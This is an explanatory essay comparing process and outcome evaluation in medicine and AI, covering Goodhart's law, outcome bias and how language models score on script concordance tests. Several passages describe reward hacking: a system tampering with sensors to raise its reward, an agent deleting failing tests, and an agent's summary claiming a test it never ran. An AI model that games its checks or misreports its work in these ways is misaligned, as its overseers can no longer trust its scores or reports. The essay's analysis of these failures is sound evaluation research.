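# Process-based and outcome-based evaluation of AI systems, and the risk of rewarding the wrong target

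## Judging work by its method or by its result

People can judge work by how it was done or by its result. A hospital inspector can check whether a surgeon ordered the right tests before operating, or count how many of the surgeon's patients survived. A teacher can mark a student's working or the final answer. Evaluators of AI systems can likewise grade the steps a system took and the reasoning it wrote, or the diagnosis, program or forecast it produced.

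A process measure scores whether the worker took prescribed steps or showed a prescribed style of reasoning, while an outcome measure scores the result the work is supposed to produce. The two often agree, but when they don't, someone who relies on only one may trust a system that fails or reject one that works. Developers also train AI models on such scores, so a badly chosen score can shape the system as well as misdescribe it.

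*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) formally defines outcome and process scores for AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task over many steps by running code or calling tools. In its notation, *a* is the agent's final answer, *c\** is the reference answer, and τ is the trace, the full record of what the agent did and what came back. An outcome score is a function M(*a*, *c\**). A process score is M(τ, *a*, *c\**), since the grader also reads the trace. Under this definition, the process grader still sees both the final answer and the reference answer, so the two scores are not independent.

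### Structure, process and outcome

The terms "process" and "outcome" come from medicine. In *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care* (1966, reprinted 2005), the public-health scholar Avedis Donabedian reviewed how researchers had tried to grade medical care and sorted their approaches under three headings. Structure is the setting, which includes the equipment, the organisation and the qualifications of the staff. Process is what the doctor does, such as running a sensitivity test before giving antibiotics for acute bronchitis. Outcome is what happens to the patient, and a typical measure is the share of surgical patients who die.

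Donabedian called outcomes the "ultimate validators" of the quality of care, but he also used process to judge what outcomes alone cannot. A death rate depends on both what medicine can achieve and how well a particular doctor applied it, and the assessor may only want to know the second. A patient with an incurable disease, for example, can die after faultless care.

The Institute of Medicine, which advises the American government on health, later combined both ideas in one definition, reproduced in NIH's *Evaluating the Quality of Health Care*. Care is good to the degree that it raises the likelihood of the health outcomes people want and fits current professional knowledge. A doctor can meet this standard even if the patient then does badly, because care has to improve the chance of health, not guarantee it.

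### One patient and four outcomes

"Outcome" can refer to any of several results in a sequence. For example, a man arrives at an emergency department with sudden, tearing chest pain because the inner wall of his aorta, the main artery from the heart, has split. The physician first produces a differential diagnosis, a list of the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The diagnosis follows, then the treatment (here, urgent surgery), and then the man lives or dies.

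When a man has a torn aorta, the physician's list of possible diagnoses, her final diagnosis and the treatment are each a result of the work before it and a means to what comes after. An examiner testing clinical reasoning may treat the list as the outcome and give credit if the torn aorta appears on it. But a physician treating the patient may have the right condition fifth on her list, settle on a heart attack, and give blood thinners, which are dangerous for a man with a torn aorta. She may get the diagnosis right in a hospital with no surgeon able to do the repair. The surgeon may do the repair well and the man may die anyway. A physician can also find the tear by luck, if she never thought of the aorta but ordered a scan to look for a clot in the lungs.

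A correct diagnosis is an outcome at one stage of care and a proxy at the next, where the assessor measures it in place of what she cares about. Donabedian described care as an unbroken chain in which each end becomes the means to a further end. He insisted that researchers check every adjacent pair of links, but observed that they more often skipped the links in between, which made their causal claims weaker the further apart the links were.

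He also classed intermediate results as part of the process. Under his classification, a test that marks a model's diagnosis right or wrong is a process measure, but AI researchers usually call it an outcome measure. This difference causes much confusion, which writers can avoid only by stating which stage of the work a test measures.

Even when work is judged by its final result, someone has to decide which result counts as good. Physicians in the 1960s considered it good medicine to treat a congenitally dislocated hip by fixing the joint in one position. Donabedian cites a study of Navajo patients for whom this result could be crippling, because they spent much of their time sitting on the floor or in the saddle.

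### The case for each

In 1974 an Institute of Medicine committee concluded that assessors should measure quality by results. One member, Mildred Morehead, dissented in an appendix, warning that neglecting process would harm efforts to improve practice. *Measuring the Quality of Medical Care* (McAuliffe, 1979) describes the dispute in detail.

One argument for judging medical care by its outcomes is that patients come for better health. Measuring results also lets an assessor avoid arguing over whose method is best. Results reflect qualities that no checklist captures, such as a physician's judgement, while a checklist records whether a doctor did something but not how well. Checklists can also penalise doctors who get good results by other methods. Jacobs and Jacobs, who designed an outcome-based audit for the American body that accredits hospitals, feared this, and also feared that process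 lists would tempt other doctors to order tests just to satisfy the list.

However, process is visible straight away, while someone can still correct it. Some outcomes take decades to appear. A bad outcome also doesn't show the assessor where the fault lay; even the accreditors' outcome audit had to go back to the steps of care to find out why a patient had done badly. In small samples, outcomes may not reveal a fault at all. McAuliffe gives the example of checks for rare complications such as an allergic reaction to a drug. A doctor who never makes the check harms only the few patients who have the allergy, and a typical audit of fifty charts may include none of them. The outcomes would then look fine even though the check was missing from every chart.

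Whether a patient lives also depends on factors other than the quality of care. In one study of surgical deaths at 34 American hospitals, the type of operation and the patients' physical condition together explained 74.4% of the variation in death rates. Another group of researchers found higher crude death rates in teaching hospitals than in non-teaching ones, and higher rates in accredited hospitals than in unaccredited ones, probably because their patients were sicker. Different outcome measures can also give different results for the same patients. In one set of patients, a grade based on symptoms had a correlation of only 0.19 with a grade based on how active the patients were, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none.

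These figures are half a century old, and statisticians have since found better ways to adjust for how ill patients were to begin with, but McAuliffe's logical argument has held up better. He argued that a treatment whose benefit would show in a randomised trial can still have no correlation, or even a negative one, with results in ordinary records, because other causes obscure its effect. He did not think this settled the matter in favour of process measures, whose validity he considered virtually unknown too.

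### The same choice in AI

Among AI researchers, the argument centred on training. In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022) explained why their organisation, Ought, which was building an AI research assistant called Elicit, had committed to process-based supervision. They credited most of the new ideas to the researchers Paul Christiano and Jon Uesato.

"Supervise Process, not Outcomes" places machine-learning systems on a spectrum. At one end, developers optimise the whole system on its final results. For example, MuZero, a program that plays Go, chess and shogi at expert level, has a component that looks like a model of the game. But because training adjusts all the components together to win, that component need not be understandable on its own. At the other end, developers break the task into steps that people understand and supervise each step directly. They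 gain confidence in the system by reasoning about its parts. Similarly, engineers had no earlier Webb telescopes to judge by, but they expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and its deployment plan.

An AI business adviser trained on outcomes would learn which trades, hires and product launches had brought the best returns, while one trained on process would imitate decisions that look good to a well-equipped human supervisor before the results are known. An intermediate version would use predicted returns only to choose among decisions that the supervisor already finds sensible. *Thoughts on process based supervision* describes a possible way to supervise process, in which the model prints out its next step, carries it out and prints the next one, while people audit a random sample of the printouts and use their grades as the training signal.

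Ought gives three arguments for process-based evaluation. First, developers have few or no results to train on for forecasts over decades, policy and theoretical research, but plenty for tasks like keeping people watching videos, so training on outcomes alone would leave AI strong in the second kind of work and weak in the first. Second, any measure of results that people can write down is a proxy that fails to separate things that seem good from things that are good. A capable enough system rewarded on such a measure will raise it by whatever means is easiest, which could include tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions. If the reward never depends on the measured result, the system gains nothing by tampering with it. Third, both approaches tend to entrench themselves, outcome-based training much more strongly, so developers need to learn how to use the process-based approach before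 anyone urgently needs it.

The argument from reach holds only if someone can cut a long task into short pieces that make sense by themselves, which the authors call the fundamental problem. Where nobody knows a good procedure, supervising the steps will mostly teach the model the supervisors' habits. The safety argument has a similar gap. A step that looks good to a supervisor is not always good, so approval of steps is also a proxy, though it gives the model less to gain from manipulating the outside world.

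The argument about timing drew the sharpest reply, from Ivan Vendrov in the comments. Stuhlmüller and Byun had imagined a process-based system that rejects any change that would improve results but make its parts unintelligible. Vendrov asked why the people maintaining such a system would build in that rule when they "would face strong pressure to optimize end-to-end for the outcome metric." Stuhlmüller and Byun had partly conceded this in their essay, where they expected the same pressure and admitted that their route to a stable process-based system was the narrower one. Vendrov thought economics gave modular systems better prospects, since a general-purpose vision module that many robot makers can reuse is cheaper than training each robot from scratch. He also doubted that a large modular system is easier to make safe than one with a clearly stated goal, and thought scarce human supervision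 might be more useful for specifying the outcome.

Vendrov has been right at least about the pressure. The developers of today's reasoning models rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, and they base the reward on whether the final answer is right.

### What a process measure is for

Much of the disagreement comes from people using process measures for different purposes. An assessor may want evidence about results she cannot yet see, or she may want to enforce a requirement that applies whatever the result. A developer may want a target to train on. A poor measure causes different problems depending on which purpose it is used for.

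As evidence, a process score is worth what it adds to a prediction. Psychologists speak of criterion validity, how well a score predicts the result it is taken to stand for. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value*, posed a stricter question, because anyone running an AI agent already knows what it cost and whether its work passed the obvious check. They define the value of a process score *S* as

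Δ(*S*) = *m*(*E* | *T*, *C*, *S*) − *m*(*E* | *T*, *C*),

where *E* is the result that matters, *T* the visible status of the work, *C* its cost, and *m* a measure of how well the items after the bar predict *E*.

In one study, agents wrote tests meant to expose a known bug in a piece of software. The visible check required the test to run and fail on the faulty code. The hidden check required it to pass after the real repair, pass again when repeated, and still fail after an unrelated change. Of 722 tests that passed the visible check, only 208 passed the hidden one. Language models then graded the agents' traces. Grades from four smaller models did not improve predictions of success by an amount the researchers could distinguish from zero. Grades from the largest model raised the AUC, the chance that a prediction ranks a random success above a random failure, by 0.050. An AUC of 0.5 is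 equivalent to a coin toss. Simple counts, such as how many files the agent read and how often it ran a test, provided most of the same gain. All the graders were fairly small open models, so a stronger one might get more from the same traces.

When Yan and colleagues told the largest grader the visible verdict, the AUC of its process score alone rose by 0.103, so the grader was then partly scoring the result rather than the method. The same concern applies to any process score whose grader knows the outcome.

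*BIABench* (Pan, Panzeri and colleagues, 2026) scored agents on both process and outcome in 16 image-analysis tasks from published biology studies. It compared the output files with each study's findings and had a model grade the method against an expert's checklist. Over 282 runs the two scores correlated at 0.29, and at 0.09 without the runs that had failed almost completely. Agentic-J had the best process score among six agents built on the same language model but came fifth on outcomes. A human expert's process scores were no better at predicting outcomes (a correlation of −0.03), though the expert graded only twenty runs. McAuliffe's warning applies here, because the tasks differed enormously in difficulty and that alone could hide a real benefit of good method. Even so, a user without an answer key could not have used the process score to distinguish right runs from wrong ones on these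 tasks.

A requirement works differently, because no result can excuse a breach of it. A surgeon who operates without consent has wronged the patient even if the operation succeeds, and the same goes for an agent that breaks the law to finish its task. Donabedian treated good record-keeping this way, as part of quality in itself as well as a source of information about the rest. An assessor may check that a patient signed the consent form but not whether the patient understood it. She may also add the requirement into a total that others read as a measure of skill. One scoring system in Donabedian's review gave clinical records 2 points out of 107, and another gave them 30 out of 100. A doctor who treated everyone well but wrote nothing down would lose less than 2% of the marks under the first and 30% under the second, and neither total would show whether the patients had suffered.

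Using a score as a training target changes the work being scored. A checklist may predict good care well until doctors are paid according to it, and then stop predicting it, a tendency known as Goodhart's law. Validating the measure beforehand gives little protection, because the doctors or the model will have changed since then. A process measure that has been poor evidence may still be useful as a target. Yan and colleagues qualify their own findings in this way, noting that rewarding good steps can help train a model even where a score for those steps adds little to what an evaluator already knows.

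## Why a method score and a result can disagree

A process score reliably predicts results only if the steps on the scoring key help cause the result, no method missing from the key works just as well, and the record matches what the worker did. Differences in difficulty between cases can also make a useless step look effective, and a real link between score and result can break once people start optimising the score.

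### Steps that do not cause the result

Suppose a company grades a coding agent on whether it writes a plan before editing any files. If the plan has no effect on the edits, the agent can earn full marks every time and still produce broken programs.

Donabedian called the missing property contributional validity, meaning that following the standard helps improve the patient's outcome. Higashi (2010) explains why it is hard to establish in *Lessons learned in the development of process quality indicators for cancer care*. Higashi's project used expert panels to rate candidate indicators and produced 206 process indicators for Japanese hospitals. A CT scan of the liver before surgery for colon cancer is standard care because the result can change the treatment, but no randomised trial had tested whether the scan helps patients. Few diagnostic procedures have had such a trial, so indicators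 for them rest largely on expert opinion.

Even a proxy that correlates with the result can mislead. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* explains that a treatment may affect survival entirely through a proxy, partly through it, or by a separate path. An assessor can judge the treatment's whole effect from the proxy only in the first case. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a new drug that reduced certain heart rhythm disturbances. Patients with these disturbances were more likely to die of heart disease, but after the drug won approval, further trials found that it increased cardiac deaths.

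### Methods missing from the key

Suppose a rubric for repairing a failed web server gives credit for reading the error log and restarting the program. An agent sees from an alert that the disk is full, clears some space and gets the server running again. It gets no credit, because whoever wrote the rubric had not thought of that repair.

In medicine the commonest version is the justified exception. Patients with a heart attack should receive aspirin, but a good doctor withholds it from someone who is allergic. Higashi compares three ways to avoid marking that doctor down:

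- Assessors can leave such patients out of the count. This denies the doctor credit for a good decision and can even lower the score. If a hospital met the standard for eight patients in ten, removing one justified exception from both numbers leaves seven in nine, or 78% instead of 80%.
- They can count the exception as compliance if the doctor recorded a reason, which is mostly what Higashi's project did.
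- They can lower the target, say from 100% to 95%, and stop examining individual exceptions. The comparison then becomes unfair if some hospitals see more exceptional patients than others.

These methods work for exceptions that doctors already recognise. They help less when a good method is new to the experts, which is a particular concern with AI systems because they may solve problems in ways people do not.

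### Records that do not match the work

A nurse might check every patient's identity but tick the box only half the time, while a colleague ticks every box at the end of the shift without having checked anyone. An assessor who reads only the forms will rank the colleague higher. An AI agent's closing summary can likewise list a test the agent never ran, so a log recorded automatically by the surrounding software is better evidence than the agent's own account.

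Some of the clinicians Higashi spoke to thought this would be unfair to rural doctors, who are too busy to keep detailed notes and can talk to their few colleagues in person. Like Donabedian, Higashi still counted documentation as part of good care, arguing that miscommunication is a major cause of medical errors.

### When hard cases distort the comparison

A checklist that has no effect on patients can appear to halve the death rate if staff complete it less often for the sickest patients. In a hypothetical hospital with 100 mildly ill and 100 gravely ill patients, staff complete the checklist for 90 of the mildly ill but only 30 of the gravely ill, whose emergencies leave little time for forms. If 10% of the mildly ill and 40% of the gravely ill die, then 21 of the 120 patients with a completed checklist die (17.5%), compared with 29 of the 80 without one (36%).

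Statisticians call it confounding when a third factor affects both the method score and the result. Confounding is one possible reason that patients who receive the full sepsis bundle, a prescribed set of steps for life-threatening infection, survive more often than patients who do not. It can also affect evaluations of an AI agent that completes all its checks on easy tasks but runs out of time on hard ones.

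In the late 1960s, the Coronary Drug Project, a clinical trial, enrolled men who had already had a heart attack. Its researchers reported in 1980 that men who took their placebo consistently survived more often than men who did not. The researchers adjusted for many differences between the two groups, but the gap remained.

Murray and Hernán (2018), in *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*, reanalyzed data on the 2,787 men on placebo. They had already shown that a gap of 10.9 percentage points in five-year survival fell to 2.5 when they adjusted better for the men's health at the start and during the trial. Their improved method gave estimates from −0.7 to 4.5 points. The margins of error were wide, so a gap of several points remains possible, but most of the apparent benefit of taking a placebo had gone. The correction required 39 measurements on each man at the start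 and repeated measurements every four months, so no one could have made it with only a compliance rate and a count of deaths.

Confounding can also hide the benefit of a step that works. A hospital with many surgical infections may respond by following the antibiotic guidelines more carefully, so careful practice coincides with bad results. *On the correlation between outcome indicators and the structure and process indicators* (Salampessy, Portrait and colleagues, 2021) reports 204 comparisons between outcome indicators and indicators of structure or process in Dutch hospitals, covering breast cancer, bowel cancer and hip replacement. Only 27 showed a statistically significant link, and in 11 of those the hospitals with better structure or process scores had worse outcomes. Indicators backed by the strongest evidence did no better. Salampessy and colleagues suggest that hospitals improving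 their practice in response to bad results may be one reason for these findings.

The trials behind those indicators may still be right because, as McAuliffe argued, other causes can hide a real benefit in ordinary records. A step can therefore have contributional validity even when the score built on it has almost no criterion validity.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when someone uses it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms behind this. Each possible state of the world *s* has a true value *G*(*s*), the goal, and a measured value *M*(*s*), the metric. Whoever sets the metric (the regulator) cannot act on *G* directly and so accepts only states where *M*(*s*) is at least some threshold *c*. Raising *c* puts more pressure on the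 metric.

**Regressional Goodhart** happens because an imperfect metric *M* equals the goal *G* plus noise, so anyone who selects for a high *M* also selects for lucky noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. If the goal and the noise are independent and follow bell curves of equal width centered on zero, the expected value of *G* is half of *M*. A system that scores 20 points above average is then expected to be only 10 points better than average. Choosing the top scorer still helps, but by less than the scores suggest. *Embedded Agency* treats this as the easiest variant to handle, since an evaluator who knows how noisy the metric is can discount the score. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that no inexact metric avoids the effect entirely.

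**Extremal Goodhart** happens when selection leads to extreme cases where the old relationship no longer holds. The evaluator may have fitted too simple a rule, such as a straight line to a curved relationship. Or the relationship itself may change past some boundary, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. Graders might find that answers with 300 words of reasoning are right more often than answers with 100, and then select for answers with 10,000 words, a length they have never examined.

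**Causal Goodhart** happens when the regulator's own intervention changes how the metric and the goal are related. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three points at which a regulator can intervene:

- On a shared cause of both. A teacher who drills students in general test-taking skills removes one of the reasons why scores on two different tests used to go together.
- On a link between the goal and the metric. If a clinic measures recovery by what patients tell the nurse, it can coach patients to sound cheerful, and the scores will rise without anyone getting better.
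- On the metric itself. A teacher can simply change the grades.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) applies the idea to reward models. Developers train these models to predict how highly people would rate an answer, then use them to train other models. Informative answers may tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model may learn to score longer answers higher. Selecting for high scores then produces longer answers that are no better. Manheim and Garrabrant use "causal" more narrowly. They would apply it to training a model to write longer answers, but would class picking the longest answers from an existing batch as regressional or extremal.

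**Adversarial Goodhart** happens when someone with different goals exploits the metric. In a story that may be a legend, the British authorities in India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe a case with no reward, in which an agent that knows how the regulator will choose can make the options it prefers score well. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* suggests that its 2022 models were too weak to manipulate a metric deliberately, but that later models might do so.

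El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law weak when optimising a metric further becomes useless for the goal, and strong when it becomes harmful. They prove that which of these applies depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how common very large errors are. If a grader is usually off by a point or two, a high score is still evidence of a good answer. But if one answer in a million gets a huge score because of a fault in the grader, a search for the highest score among many millions of answers will probably select one of those.

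Final-result scores are also metrics, so all four mechanisms apply to them. For example, if a developer rewards an agent for passing tests, the agent might delete the tests that fail.

### The arithmetic of all-or-nothing scoring

A method score can look terrible simply because of how the examiner adds up the marks. Suppose an exam describes a patient with chest pain and lists eight conditions, and a model has to decide whether each one belongs in the differential diagnosis. The model judges each condition correctly with probability 0.81, and its errors are independent. The probability that it gets all eight right is

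0.81⁸ ≈ 0.185.

Under all-or-nothing scoring, which the PrIME-LLM benchmark for medical AI uses, this model fails more than 81% of its cases even though 81% of its judgements are correct. On average it gets about six and a half of the eight conditions right. If one of the eight is a torn aorta, the model judges that condition correctly 81% of the time.

The failure rate also rises with the length of the list. The same model would get full marks on 43% of cases with four conditions and on about 3% of cases with sixteen. All-or-nothing scoring can also exaggerate differences between models. A model with 90% accuracy on each condition gets all eight right 43% of the time, so its nine-point lead over the first model on single judgements becomes more than 24 points on whole cases.

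In practice, errors are rarely independent. A model that misunderstands a case will probably get several of its conditions wrong, so the same number of errors leaves more of the other cases perfect. If the model got every case either entirely right or entirely wrong, it would pass 81% of them. A reader therefore cannot work out the accuracy of the individual judgements from the pass rate alone.

All-or-nothing scoring suits work in which a single mistake ruins the result. A pharmacist who gives the right patient the right drug at ten times the right dose should not get two marks out of three. A mistake in a list of possible diagnoses usually does less harm, because the doctor will order tests and revise the list.

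### Why evaluators turn to process anyway

Results are noisy, and rare results are especially so. Suppose one hospital has a death rate of 1% for some operation and another has a rate of 2%. An assessor wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power), while accepting a 5% chance of announcing a difference where none exists (5% significance). *Estimating sample sizes for binary, ordered categorical, and continuous outcomes* (1995) sets out methods for such problems. A common formula for the number of patients needed in each group is

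*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two death rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen significance and power. With rates of 0.01 and 0.02, this gives 7.84 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300 patients per hospital. A hospital that does 200 such operations a year would need more than eleven years to collect them, even though its patients may be dying at twice the rate of its neighbour's.

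Mant and Hicks (1995), in *Detecting differences in quality of care*, compared process and outcome measures using two hypothetical hospitals with the same kinds of patients, each admitting 450 people a year with heart attacks. From published trials, they estimated that full use of four proven treatments could cut the death rate from 30% to 14%. If one hospital never used the treatments and the other used them enough to lower its death rate to 25%, three years of mortality data would be just enough to reveal the difference. Treatment records would reveal it after 27 patients in each hospital. Detecting a difference of one percentage point in death rates would take 73 years of mortality data or four months of treatment records.

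Checking whether a step in care was taken requires fewer patients than measuring outcomes, and the difference is largest when the step prevents only some of the bad outcomes. Lilford, Chilton and colleagues calculated in *Evaluating policy and service interventions* that a study of outcomes needs about four times as many patients as a study of process even if every bad outcome comes from failing to take the step. If only a quarter of the risk comes from that failure, the outcome study has to be more than 200 times larger.

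Both calculations assume that the step works. Mant and Hicks considered only treatments that trials had already shown to save lives, and they warned against monitoring any process without such evidence. They also left out factors that a list of drugs doesn't cover, such as the skill of the team that responds to cardiac arrests. Lilford and colleagues recommend measuring outcomes when a change affects many steps slightly, as hiring more nurses does. One study they cite counted an average of 178 clinical processes a day for each patient in intensive care, too many to audit in full. Measuring outcomes can also be cheaper when scoring the process would require watching staff at work and the assessor expects a large effect on results.

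Unlike hospitals, AI evaluators can often run a system thousands of times on tasks with known answers. When they can, small samples are no longer a reason to prefer process scores. Small samples remain a problem for rare failures and for work whose results take years to appear.

### Outcome bias

People who judge by results often look at a single case, where luck can matter more than skill. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) tested whether people judge a decision more harshly after bad luck, even when they know everything the decision-maker knew.

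In their first experiment, 20 undergraduates rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man had chest pain that kept him from working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to operate. Students rated the decision 0.85 on average when they read that the operation had succeeded and −0.05 when they read that the man had died. In 44% of the 140 matched pairs of ratings, they rated the decision higher after a success, and in 9% they rated it higher after a failure. Seven of the eight students asked afterwards agreed that the outcome should not count, but those seven had shown the bias too.

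The sample was tiny, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) found the same effect in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, which repeated the bypass case with 692 people online. Each participant read only one ending, and the average rating was 1.78 after success and 0.68 after failure. Unlike the students in 1988, most of these participants thought the outcome should count, so many of their ratings were consistent with their own standard. But even among the 44 who thought it should not count, the averages were 1.71 after success and 0.96 after failure.

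The students may have suspected that the physician knew more than the story told them, so Baron and Hershey also tested monetary gambles with stated odds. On a scale from −30 to 30, forty students rated the same choice about 10 points higher when it won. They also rated a choice about 5 points higher when the rejected option would have turned out worse. In another experiment, students predicted a physician's future competence, knowing that other staff had carried out the operation. Good outcomes raised these predictions by only 3.4 points on a 100-point scale.

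The last experiment tested whether people would let someone else decide for them. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students to imagine that a classmate was choosing between two decks of cards for them both, and that a red card would win each of them $20. One deck had equal numbers of red and black cards, and the make-up of the other was unknown. In two versions of the story, the classmate drew from the unknown deck first and then switched to the ordinary one, losing both draws in one version and winning both in the other. Switching makes sense after a black card, which suggests that the unknown deck has fewer red cards, but not after a red card. The classmate who lost had therefore decided better than the one who won. Yet after the two losses, 12 students became less willing to let the classmate choose for them again and 3 became more willing. After the two wins, 13 became more willing and 1 became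 less willing.

Baron and Hershey's conclusion still allows people to consider outcomes. An outcome is fair evidence when the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, because a disaster makes it more likely that someone overlooked a warning. A run of outcomes can also teach people the odds for next time. But a result should not change the judge's view of a decision when the judge already has all the relevant facts.

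An AI benchmark can penalize a reasonable decision if its answer key is based on what happened later. Helzner (2026), in *Evaluating AI Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes a system that decides which insurance claims need a specialist. If a claim sent for ordinary handling later turns into an expensive lawsuit, the people who build the test set may label the decision wrong, even if nothing in the file pointed to trouble. Helzner proposes also checking whether the system's choices respond sensibly to changes in the probabilities and the stakes, according to a standard stated in advance. One such standard is maximizing expected utility, which means weighting the value of each possible result by its probability and choosing the option with the highest total. This check needs no answer key, but a system can pass it with badly mistaken probabilities. Finding that error requires comparing the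 system's forecasts with what happened over many claims.

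## Reanalyses of the scoring keys used to test medical reasoning

An examiner can keep luck from affecting her view of a doctor's reasoning by ignoring what happened to the patient and asking whether the doctor reasoned as other experts would. Medical schools do this with written tests and checklists that an observer fills in, and AI researchers have started giving one of the written tests to language models. The result depends on the scoring key, the list of answers or steps that earn credit. Researchers who studied these keys found that people can lose marks for stating a sound judgement too strongly or for skipping steps they may not need.

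### How the script concordance test works

Each item in a script concordance test gives the examinee a short case, a hypothesis about it (a diagnosis, an investigation or a treatment) and a new fact. The examinee rates how the fact affects the hypothesis, from −2 (much weaker) through 0 (no difference) to +2 (much stronger). The name comes from "illness scripts", psychologists' term for the organised knowledge that lets an experienced doctor recognise a disease quickly. People with better scripts should react to new facts more as experienced clinicians do, and scores on these tests tend to rise with training.

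The key has no single correct answer. Instead, a panel of experts takes the test, and an examinee's answer earns credit according to how many panellists chose it:

credit = votes for the examinee's answer ÷ votes for the most popular answer.

Wan, Tor and Hudson, in *Examining response process validity of script concordance testing*, set out this formula for a panel of ten. Suppose a 45-year-old woman arrives with sudden breathlessness. The hypothesis is a blood clot in her lungs, and the new fact is a pulse of 95 beats a minute, which is quick but still within the normal range. Ten panellists might answer like this:

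| Answer | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panellists who chose it | 0 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Credit | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

An examinee who answers 0 gets full credit, and one who answers +1 gets 3/5 credit. The final score is the average credit over all items, as a percentage.

This is a process measure, since nobody checks whether the woman had a clot. In a guide for teachers, Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues, including the test's inventor, Bernard Charlin, present the partial credit as deliberate. The cases are meant to be ill-defined, and the scoring accounts for experts' disagreement about them.

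### Why strong answers earn less

In *Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test scores*, Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage (2013) argued that this kind of key is logically inconsistent. In the example above, +2 and −1 earn the same credit although they point in opposite directions. If half of a panel chose −1 and the other half +1, both answers would earn full marks, and an examinee who chose 0 would get nothing.

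They also objected to how researchers had measured the test's reliability. Most studies reported coefficient alpha, which depends on how closely scores on a test's items correlate with one another. Researchers generally ignored whether a different panel, or the same panel on another day, would have produced the same key. With ten panellists, a single vote can change an answer's credit considerably. If one of the five people who chose 0 in the example had chosen +1 instead, the two answers would have tied at four votes each, and the credit for +1 would have risen from 0.6 to 1.

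The most damaging finding in these reanalyses is that the scoring favours the middle of the scale over the ends. Test designers avoid items on which the whole panel agrees, because those could just as well be ordinary multiple-choice questions. On the remaining items, the panel's votes spread out. Votes around +2 can only spread towards the middle, while the middle gains votes from both sides, so an answer of 0 often earns some credit even when it isn't the most popular.

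A made-up pair of items shows how much this can matter. In the first, the new fact supports the hypothesis, and the votes for answers −2 to +2 are 0, 0, 3, 5 and 2. In the second, the fact counts against the hypothesis, and the votes are 2, 5, 3, 0 and 0. An examinee who sees which way each fact points but always picks the strongest answer in that direction earns 0.4 on each item. Someone who answers 0 both times without reading the questions earns 0.6 on each. Random guessing would also earn 0.4 on average, so the first examinee does no better than chance despite seeing which way both facts point.

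Lineberry and colleagues reanalysed scores from a real test and found that examinees could have raised their scores drastically by never choosing −2 or +2. Someone who answered 0 to every item would have outscored most examinees who used the scale as intended. The researchers concluded that they could not recommend this kind of scoring.

### How far the problem extends

Lubarsky, Gagnon and Charlin (2013) defended the test the same year in *Scoring the Script Concordance Test*, calling the scoring "not a black and white issue". Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage (2014) answered in *Script concordance tests* that strong inferences about examinees require stronger evidence.

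Later data partly support both sides. The reanalysed test had a panel of only eight, and scores become much less reliable with fewer than ten panellists. On three other published tests, each with at least fifteen panellists, an examinee who answered 0 throughout would have scored between 0.7 and 2.2 standard deviations below the average. If scores follow a bell curve, that examinee would have beaten nearly a quarter of examinees on one test and almost nobody on another.

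A common pass mark is two standard deviations below the average. On two of the three tests, a person who answered 0 to every question would have passed by that standard. Random guessing would have failed on all three. Real examinees did not seem to be exploiting this, since only 21% to 31% of their answers were 0.

Designers can reduce the points gained from the trick by removing items for which the panel's most common answer was 0, or by adding items for which it is −2 or +2. However, removing the zeros makes the test worse at measuring whether people can recognise that a fact is irrelevant, which is one of the skills it is supposed to measure.

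Both repairs still depend on the panel's answers meaning what they appear to mean. Perdrix (2026) and two colleagues asked sixteen experienced physiotherapists to answer 21 items and briefly justify each answer. In 37 of the 336 answers, the number on the scale did not clearly fit the justification. The mismatch was certain in only six of these, and in twenty the justification was too incomplete to tell. A statistical search for surprising answers flagged eleven, but only three of those were among the 37, and none were among the six certain mismatches.

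One panellist also differed sharply from the others on five items, and two researchers independently judged those answers invalid. Under the usual scoring, any examinee who made the same mistakes would have earned some credit. Perdrix also cites earlier research that found that experts underuse the extremes of the scale, and that some choose 0 when they are unsure how to respond, not only when they think the new fact makes no difference.

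### Language models take the test

McCoy and colleagues gave the test to AI models in a study that *NEJM AI* published in 2025. According to the PcMED Project's summary, *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, they tested ten language models on 750 items from ten sets, nine of them newly released. They compared the models' results with those of 1,070 medical students, 193 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 300 attending physicians (fully trained specialists).

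OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 67.8%, followed by GPT-4o at 63.9%, o1-preview at 58.2%, DeepSeek R1 at 55.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview at 52.1%. All but GPT-4o are reasoning models, which developers train to write out a chain of thought before answering. The reasoning models matched or beat students on several of the tests but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians. In *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, an earlier version of the study with four models, McCoy and colleagues had already reported that o1-preview did worse than GPT-4o. This surprised them because other medical benchmarks had ranked o1-preview higher.

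They attributed the low scores to overconfidence. The models chose −2 and +2 too often and failed to recognise "when new information should not alter clinical hypotheses". PcMED Project also suggested that training a model to explain its thinking step by step might make it less flexible when a case is uncertain.

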